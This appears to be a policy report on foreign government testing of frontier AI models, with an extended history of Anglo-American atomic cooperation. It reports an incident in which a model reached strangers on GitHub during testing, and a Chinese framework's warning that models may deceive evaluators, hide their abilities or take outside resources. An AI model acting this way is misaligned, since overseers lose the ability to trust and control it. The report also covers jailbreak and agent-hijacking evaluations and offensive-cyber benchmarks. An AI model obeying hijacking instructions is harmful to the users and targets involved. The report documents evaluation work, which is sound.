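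It is also unclear whether Japan, Singapore or any other government with its own institute got early access to a Mythos-class model. Anthropic extended Mythos to another 150 companies in 15 countries, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*, but a bank using the model to repair its own software is very different from a government institute testing it for dangerous abilities. By Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 as of early September, which rules out every foreign government.

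### The British argument over a legal duty

The best argument for Britain's voluntary system is its record. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was already getting recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. In early August, after the institute's own testing accident, he was still defending voluntary testing without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 less than two months after his evidence.

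Voluntary testing can also go deeper than a law could easily require, as OpenAI's close work with the British testers in 2025 showed. Parliament could order a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it could not easily make the company's engineers helpful. Companies might respond to a legal duty by doing only what it requires. A law that set only a minimum level of access would reduce this risk, since companies could still offer more.

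Under the voluntary system, a company can withdraw whenever it likes. The Commons business and trade committee warned about this, and Labour promised compulsory testing when it was in opposition. Legislation would have to specify what the institute tests. As eWeek noted, a duty could cover only the model, or the model together with the tools, passwords and internet access that turn it into an agent. In the July accident, Mythos 5 could reach strangers on GitHub only because the testers had given it internet access, so a law that covered only the model would miss part of the danger.

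Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to support British companies that test AI, help set standards for tests in critical infrastructure, and do more research on how to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. This would give the institute useful work during another American hold, but it would not help the institute warn British hospitals about what a new model could break into on launch day.

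A British law cannot compel a foreign government to release a model, which is the most difficult objection to such a law. In September the obstacle was the White House, and British law applies to companies that do business in Britain, not to American officials. A British law also couldn't protect a company from punishment in the United States for breaking US export controls.

Suppose Britain had already required companies to let the institute test every frontier model before selling it there. OpenAI would have complied by doing what it did anyway with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic would have had no duty to share Mythos 5.1, because it was not offering the model in Britain. If the White House wanted to review a model first, the company could have obeyed both governments only by delaying its British launch until the Americans had finished and the institute had tested it. British businesses would have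 waited for a product that their American competitors were already using. Some companies might have skipped Britain altogether, which would cost them much less than leaving the EU.

A law could still help despite this objection, because the September request was apparently not a binding order. A company that wanted to cooperate with the British could have told the White House that it was legally required to and would lose sales if it didn't. The administration would then have had a reason to finish its review quickly. But it might equally have treated the law as an attack on American companies and retaliated. British ministers got the request withdrawn in October without a law.

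Parliament has more power over Google DeepMind because the company is based in London. Parliament could require access to models developed in Britain, whether or not they are sold there, which would close the gap that the EU left for unreleased models. But if the duty were too strict, DeepMind's American owner, Google, could move its most sensitive work to California.

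## Testing Chinese models that anyone can download

Foreign governments can test many of China's leading AI models without an invitation or legal power, because the developers publish the weights. CAISI, the American testing centre, has published tests of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some of the same models, and in July 2026 the two tested a Moonshot model together shortly before the company released its weights.

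### Availability without consent

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one such test. The testers downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers, with the settings Z.ai recommends. They never used Z.ai's online service. To check their set-up, they reproduced the company's scores on two public tests.

Testing a downloaded model avoids two problems that evaluators of closed models face. The developer cannot log the testers' questions, and nobody can cut off access to the model partway through testing, as the US government did to foreign users of Mythos 5 in June 2026.

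A tester who downloads a model does not get the extras that a consenting developer can offer, such as a helpful-only version or time with its engineers. The developer has no duty to answer questions about the files it has published.

CAISI still needed consent for the American models in its comparison. To measure the full abilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, it tested them with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

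### DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, whose R1 model had become popular worldwide that year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the testers compared the DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

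CAISI later published a table with most of these models' scores on eight of the tests. These are five of them, with DeepSeek's best model, V3.1:

| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking competition challenges (Cybench) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 36.7% | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% |
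| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 79.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 77.6% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 72.9% |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, but the other American models did not. V3.1 beat Opus 4 at maths and gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight tests.

DeepSeek did much worse on security. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

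The evaluation's claim about price was weaker. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, so the result does not show that American models are cheaper in general.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not explain how the testers got access or whether Moonshot agreed. They may have used the public service like any other customer. The way the model was hosted meant they could run only some of their hacking tests, which suggests they were not running it on their own machines.

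Their main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. The testers also used The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated break-in from earlier British tests.

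| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reported the American average for ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and noted that the institutes did not name the models behind it. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

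The institutes called the results preliminary. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. Scores on this test can also differ between reports. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 about 21% two weeks earlier, three points below its score in the joint assessment. The institutes reported no biology results.

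Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British institute had planned to test them as it had other open-weight models, but its list of publications up to late October includes no such test.

### How far the open models trail

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

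The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In The Last Ones, which tests longer attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking, so it was probably more than seven months behind the best models on long attacks.

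The institute had not tuned its software for the open models, so they may be slightly better than they looked. It also warned against assuming that open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's result in The Last Ones supports this caution, since it averaged 17 steps three months after Mythos Preview had averaged 22.

Later evidence is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put the gap in general ability at up to nine months, as the US made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and American developers made their models harder to copy. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that in a private test in November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in simulated web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and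 OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models.

Governments can use the gap between closed and open models to prepare. If a closed model can break into a type of network today, criminals may have an open model that can do the same within a year, and nobody will be able to monitor how they use it or cut off their access. A government therefore learns about this danger earlier by testing closed American models than by waiting to download Chinese ones.

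### What a download cannot provide

When a tester can download the weights, everyone else can too. The tester can warn the public and help protect networks, but the developer can no longer delay the release or fix the model before releasing it.

Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because Moonshot offered the model to users eleven days before it was due to publish the weights. During those eleven days, the institutes reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. It is not publicly known whether they warned Moonshot privately or whether the company changed anything before publishing the weights.

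A download also contains only the version the developer chose to publish. The company may have a stronger model in development, or one without refusals, and outsiders cannot examine either. Testers can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, but CAISI did not do this with GLM-5.2 and treated its safeguard results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse the model.

Testers also can't learn much from the weights about the protections on the company's own service. Z.ai may filter questions, watch for suspicious accounts and ban users, but the download includes none of those protections. CAISI warned that tests of the company's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI's findings apply to a business or a criminal running the model privately, but may not apply to someone using the Z.ai website.

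### Whether a rival's evaluation can be fair

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates" and described relying on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader in Beijing could reasonably have seen this as promotion of American AI.

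Chinese commentators have made broader accusations of this kind. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. According to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), an editor introducing a Chinese translation of the think tank's report wrote that such talk of security threats ultimately served to lobby the American state to suppress China. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that Chinese state media have accused the US of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

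CAISI's published methods address part of this charge. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the model did well. It found a lag of about eight months, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose implied about two. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written, and the model scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

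CAISI has also published results that would not help sell American models. It found that V4 Pro cost less than its closest American competitor on five of seven tests, a change from its 2025 finding on price. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that the testers tried and refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

Because the weights are public, Z.ai or anyone else with enough computers can rerun the public tests and dispute the scores, which outsiders can't do for an unreleased model. But some of CAISI's tests are private, including the hijacking test and one of its software tests, so critics can't check those results the same way.

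Evaluators can also use good methods and still disagree about which questions are worth asking. CAISI measured how often models repeat the Chinese government's narratives, and a Chinese evaluator could equally test for American narratives. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 assessment makes it look slightly more impartial, since Britain has less of a commercial stake in the result. But Britain also depends on Washington's goodwill for access to American models, so Beijing is unlikely to see Britain as neutral.

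The scores may have less political influence than either side assumes. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind for a year, while people in Washington still talk as if China were about to win.

### How the Chinese state steers its developers

China's binding rules mostly cover AI applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to assess a frontier model's dangerous abilities or publish the results, according to research by the American firm SemiAnalysis, reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

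The Chinese government acknowledged these dangers on 14 September 2026 in a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee drew up under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The framework warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or take control of outside resources without permission, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). But SemiAnalysis found that the framework creates no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do.

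Without such duties, Chinese companies publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis found results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading companies had released since 2021, and only nine of those 31 had results by launch. The companies may have tested more models in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The lack of published results makes a foreign government's own tests of the published weights more valuable, because it often has no other evidence.

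The Chinese government also encourages the open releases that make those tests possible. President Xi Jinping has urged other countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Openness suits China while its companies are trying to win users from American competitors. If a Chinese model became the most capable at hacking, Beijing might prefer not to release its weights, and foreign evaluators would then need Beijing's permission to test it.

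It is unclear whether Chinese developers count as nationalized for the purposes of foreign testing. Rules about what a chatbot may do to its users don't show who decides which outsiders can see an unreleased model. Z.ai's public listing in Hong Kong doesn't settle the question either.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had already released every model tested, including Kimi K3, so none of these tests involved a Chinese developer or agency giving a foreign government an unreleased model. It is an open question whether one has done so in other cases, perhaps in private.

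### The US-China dialogue

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the US to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, until Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed on a new dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

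At their next summit, in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a high-level exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI planned by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The international network of institutes shares methods in much the same way. Bessent did not mention letting either country test the other's models.

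Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met.

Even an exchange of methods depends on who attends. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries, expertise in testing models and official authority often lie with different people. If the United States sends only diplomats and trade officials this time, its delegation may have nobody who can explain how an evaluation works.

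## Britain's exclusion from the US atomic programme, 1946 to 1958

In 1946 the United States passed a law that put atomic energy under government ownership, which it has never done with a frontier AI developer. The law also barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with foreigners. Congress made no exception for the British, although British scientists had helped the United States develop atomic energy. Britain had to develop its own bombs and did not regain access to American designs until 1958.

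### The wartime promises

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. A British committee reported that July that a bomb was possible, perhaps within two years, and its findings helped persuade President Franklin Roosevelt to expand the American effort. In October Roosevelt offered to coordinate the two programmes or even run them jointly. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, did not reply until December, and the programmes stayed separate. By 1943 the Americans had overtaken the British, and Churchill now needed the partnership Roosevelt had offered.

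Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against third parties or give them information about it without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully, but a joint committee in Washington had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design and running of large plants. Churchill also let Roosevelt decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

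The Quebec Agreement was about winning the "present War". In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note, the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, at Roosevelt's home in New York State. It provided for "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

The US Senate had not approved either document as a treaty, so neither could override an American law. Both were also extremely secret. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), a treaty record, lists the Quebec Agreement as in force from the day it was signed, but the British government did not publish the agreement until 1954. According to Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates, Churchill told MPs that year that an official had cut the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", out of the Cabinet records in red ink.

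The secrecy soon weakened the promises. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible for atomic energy had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park note. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photograph of their copy, which Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### The dispute over "full and effective cooperation"

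In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a statement with Canada's prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Within months they disagreed about what that phrase meant. Britain planned to build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Truman told Attlee that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

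Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later described the American objections in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Officials worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack. They also thought the United Nations Charter would require them to register any new agreement, and that the publicity could upset UN talks on controlling atomic energy.

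Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own wartime work to join the American project and was entitled to help in return. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, where they benefited, but much less on the information Britain needed.

Truman's reading had some support in the Quebec text, which left the exchange of information about plants to case-by-case approval, but it was much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park note. The British could not enforce either document, however, and Congress was already writing a law that would settle the matter.

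### State ownership and restricted data

Truman signed the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime project from the army. The main provisions were:

- The commission owned every plant that could make enough fissionable material (such as plutonium) for a bomb, apart from small research facilities, and all the fissionable material in the country.
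- "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe.
- American officials could not exchange information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.
- The commission could not give fissionable material to a foreign government.

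Private companies could still run the plants as contractors, but they had to accept frequent inspections, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate anyone who would see restricted data. The industry therefore counted as nationalized under the definition used for AI developers, even where a private company employed the staff.

The law was the first American statute to establish a programme to restrict the spread of information, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. It defined restricted data so broadly that a fact about reactors was secret from the moment someone discovered it. The historian Andrew Brown notes that sharing such data became punishable by death, though a court could impose that penalty only if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. An official who only wanted to help Britain risked up to 20 years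 in prison.

Congress allowed international agreements to override the Act only if they were treaties approved by the Senate or agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress". The word "hereafter" excluded the promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park.

### What Congress knew

Most members of Congress had never heard of those promises, and the administration did not tell them. The bill's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had not set out to exclude Britain. According to Brown, McMahon's original version offered some prospect of international scientific exchange. Congress tightened the bill in 1946, after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist, Alan Nunn May.

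Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, according to Hansard. By Churchill's account, McMahon replied that the Act would not have passed if he had seen the agreement earlier. This has encouraged the view that Britain's exclusion was an unintended result of keeping the agreement secret.

Congress might have written a softer law if it had known about the wartime agreements in 1946, but there are reasons to doubt this. When the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, on which McMahon sat, learned of the agreements in 1947, some senators were furious that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs. They wanted to cancel the agreements rather than honour them, so Congress could also have denounced them a year earlier if it had known.

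### The uranium bargain of 1948

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Since 1946 the two countries had split newly available ore equally, and Britain's share was piling up unused while the American bomb programme was running short.

In January 1948 the two countries and Canada agreed a "modus vivendi", an informal arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee what the Americans had gained:

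- All the uranium from the Belgian Congo, the main supplier, for the next two years.
- Most of Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons, apart from a working reserve, and 250 tons that had been on their way to Britain.
- The end of the British veto over using the bomb.

Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas and was no longer bound by the clause that let the president limit its commercial use of atomic energy. Lovett told the committee that the exchange favoured the United States: "We stand to learn more than we give." He was defending the deal to sceptical legislators, so he had a reason to play down what Britain got. But Arneson's later summary also describes the Americans as more restrictive than the British wanted, and attributes this to the 1946 Act.

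The British negotiators had orders not to give up any uranium, but they gave up most of it and got very little in return, partly because American officials could not legally offer much more. A foreign government bargaining with a state monopoly can run into the same problem if the officials it negotiates with cannot change the law.

### Fuchs and the question of British security

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Britain and the United States were then discussing a combined programme, in which the Americans would make most of the bombs and give Britain a share. In February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb on the British team at Los Alamos and passed its design to Moscow.

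The talks collapsed after Fuchs's arrest. They already had opponents in Washington and might have failed anyway, but the arrest made a generous deal politically impossible. The Americans had relied on British officials' clearance of Fuchs. Every exchange with Britain depended on British vetting, which now looked unreliable.

The Fuchs case was a weaker argument for excluding Britain than it seemed. Fuchs had spied during the war, when the two countries were working together, and the 1946 Act could not undo that. Americans at Los Alamos had also passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The case did show that better vetting was necessary, and later laws and agreements required it.

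*Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the commission to share restricted data on reactors and on the production of fissionable material, but not on weapon design. Before any sharing, the commissioners had to agree unanimously and consider the other country's security adequate, the National Security Council had to recommend the arrangement in writing, the president had to approve it, and the Joint Committee had to have 30 days' notice.

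### Measurements without designs

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952. British leaders hoped the test would impress Washington enough to restore the partnership. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful, which left Britain years behind again.

During this period the Americans let the British study US tests to a limited extent. Churchill told the Commons on 6 April 1954 that no British technical observers had watched the recent hydrogen bomb explosions in the Pacific. But according to Hansard, the Americans had let Britain collect scientific data on the effects, and a Royal Air Force aircraft had flown near the site some hours after the explosion of 1 March. Britain had given the Americans similar facilities at its own test in Australia.

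Britain and the United States each let the other measure what its weapon did, at a time when American law forbade any sharing of the design. This is the nearest atomic equivalent to foreign testing of an AI model. The measurements could still reveal something about the design, because radioactive debris contains clues to how a bomb works. A tester can similarly learn something about a model's design from its answers.

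Churchill tried to get more from President Dwight Eisenhower in the summer of 1954. According to Hansard, he reported afterwards that American law bound the president as well as his officials. A new Atomic Energy Act later that year let the United States tell its allies such things as the size, weight and effects of its weapons, but Congress still did not allow it to share the important design details.

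From the late 1950s the United States also supplied bombs for British aircraft while keeping them in American custody. The RAF could plan to use them in a war, but did not own them and could not take them apart to learn how to build its own.

### Sputnik and the change in the law

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. Three weeks later Eisenhower met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in Washington and promised to ask Congress to relax the law.

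Britain had begun testing hydrogen bomb designs in May, with disappointing results, and had its first real success on 8 November. In between, a fire burned for days in a Windscale reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret, partly because he feared it would turn Congress against cooperation.

Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958. It allowed the United States to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The Joint Committee understood this to mean a country that could already design, make and test a range of weapons by itself, and Britain was the only ally that could.

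The condition was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Giving designs to a country without them might create a new nuclear power, but Britain was already one. American help would save Britain time and money, and keep the two countries from duplicating each other's work.

### What the 1958 agreement allowed

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it came into force on 4 August. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959) contains the original text. The main terms were:

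| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Military planning | Each side shares secret information that both consider necessary for defence plans, training, assessing enemies, delivery systems and military reactors |
| Weapon designs | Each side shares information that it considers necessary to improve the other's ability to design and make weapons |
| Submarines | Britain may buy one complete nuclear propulsion plant, and uranium to fuel it for ten years |
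| Weapons | Neither side may transfer a complete atomic weapon |
| Use | The recipient may use what it gets only for defence plans in both countries' interests, unless they agree otherwise for civil uses |

Britain gained no automatic right to any particular secret. Each government could share information only if it decided that doing so would help its own defence without unreasonable risk, and the country that held a weapon design decided whether the other needed it.

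Neither side could let its security standards fall below those in force when the agreement began. The sender could specify who was allowed to see its information, and the recipient could not pass it to a third country without permission, unless the sender had already given that country the same information.

Britain also gained protection against a sudden end to the exchange of information. Either side could end it only with a year's notice, and only after the first ten years or at the end of a later five-year term. According to Hansard, a 1959 amendment let Britain buy components from the United States after the text had been before Congress for 60 days.

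Between 1962 and 1991 the British also carried out 24 underground weapons tests at the American site in Nevada. The devices were Britain's own, so this did not give the British a right to examine American weapons. The tests still show how far trust had recovered, because the United States let a foreign weapons team work for decades at one of its most secret sites.

The agreement is still in force. IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) includes amendments up to July 2024, the last of which removed the need to renew the provisions on transferring materials and equipment regularly. Congress has kept the principle of the 1946 Act, and the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* section still bans exchanges of restricted data with other countries except under specific powers. Under the Code, before several kinds of military information can be shared, the president must find that sharing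 poses no unreasonable risk and that the other country contributes materially to mutual defence.

### Why Britain got back in

Historians have explained the restoration by Britain's own achievements, the Soviet threat and the friendship between Eisenhower and Macmillan.

Britain's own achievements may help explain why its exclusion ended, since Congress made progress on weapons a condition of sharing designs, and a country with its own bombs could offer something in return. But Britain had been a nuclear power since 1952 without getting American designs. Eisenhower also made his promise two weeks before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test, so the test can't have prompted the promise, though it may have helped to persuade Congress.

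Sputnik explains the timing better. It made duplicated work among allies look too wasteful to continue, and the United States already wanted to base missiles in Britain. But the Soviet bomb of 1949 had also frightened Washington, and the talks that followed still failed. France faced the same Soviet threat in 1958 and did not receive weapon designs, because it had no bomb. It did not get a comparable agreement after its first test in 1960 either, so a shared enemy and a working bomb were not enough to secure one.

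Personal trust may account for part of that difference. Eisenhower and Macmillan had worked together in North Africa during the war, and both wanted to repair the damage from the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt. Eisenhower had also long thought the 1946 Act unfair to Britain. But his goodwill had led to only modest changes between January 1953, when he became president, and the launch of Sputnik.

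The most plausible account is that Britain's weapons made it eligible and Sputnik persuaded Congress to act. Good relations between the leaders meant that the British had a proposal ready when the opportunity came. Restoring the exchange of designs still required a change in the law.

### What carries over to AI testing

A foreign evaluator's request is much easier to grant than Britain's was, because the evaluator asks only to test someone else's model, whereas Britain wanted to build weapons. A government that refuses to reveal how its model works could still let foreigners measure what the model does, as the Americans did with their hydrogen bombs. A request for the model's weights would be closer to Britain's request for designs.

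The test flights are only a partly encouraging precedent for access to AI models. The United States could not hide a hydrogen bomb explosion, and fallout drifted across borders, so it gave up little by letting an ally take measurements. But a government can keep an AI model secret for months, so foreign testers may not know to ask for access.

The "substantial progress" condition is also a poor fit for AI testing. A tester that has never built a frontier model does not learn to build one by asking it questions. A more sensible condition would require skill at testing and security. After its accident in July 2026, the British institute has a stronger case on testing than on security.

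The legal parallel is closer, because Britain's access to American models rests on assurances similar to Roosevelt's promises, which did not bind Congress or survive a change of president in any useful form. The White House could drop its September 2026 request within weeks, whereas a statute like the 1946 Act would have been far harder to reverse. But a formal agreement like the 1958 one would have made British access harder to cut off in the first place.

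Delays in access matter more for AI models than they did for nuclear weapons. Britain managed without American designs for twelve years because it could develop its own, and the information it eventually received was still useful. An evaluator that receives a model twelve months late has missed the model's release, and probably its successor's too.

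## Foreign inspectors at state-owned nuclear sites

The United States opened its nuclear weapons programme to Britain, a close ally, in 1958. Governments have also let rivals and international inspectors examine state-owned nuclear programmes, but on much narrower terms.

### Voluntary safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member has to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its nuclear material is not going into weapons. These checks are called safeguards, a term that has a different meaning for AI models.

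The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets, while American and British competitors would be exempt. In December 1967 the United States and Britain responded by offering to let inspectors into their civil plants. All five states made voluntary agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and these came into force between 1978 and 1989.

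The host government gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The United States and Britain offer all their nuclear facilities except those that matter to national security, but each government decides which facilities to exclude on those grounds. France, Russia and China offer only the facilities they designate. The agency has no right to visit an excluded site to check whether the exclusion is justified.

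Inspectors have visited few sites in practice. The United States listed well over 200 facilities as eligible, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually inspected only a handful at a time. It had little reason to inspect more, because its staff were more useful in countries where missing plutonium could mean a new nuclear-armed state. Inspectors learn very little about a country that already has thousands of warheads by confirming that a civil plant's accounts are in order.

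A host could also change its mind. *The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, says that the United States put 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards in 1993 but could have withdrawn the material at will. Voluntary safeguards addressed a complaint about fairness but gave outsiders almost no view of the weapons programmes. A government could similarly offer only the AI models it doesn't mind foreigners testing.

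### Measuring a rival's bomb test

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in 1988, when each let the other come to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion. The experiment grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified the treaty, though both said they were keeping to it.

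Throughout the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit on the size of nuclear tests. It had estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the rock under the Soviet sites, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates explosions where the rock absorbs less. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Americans corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested. With the best correction, all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, given the normal scatter in such measurements.

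President Ronald Reagan wanted measurements at the test site itself, using an American system called CORRTEX. The two governments agreed in December 1987 to try it out together. It works as follows:

1. Workers drill a shaft for the bomb and a second, parallel hole about ten metres away.
2. The visitors lower an electrical cable into the second hole and time how long pulses take to travel down it and back.
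3. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and makes it shorter, so the pulses return sooner.
4. The visitors calculate how fast the shock wave spread, and from that the explosion's energy, or yield.

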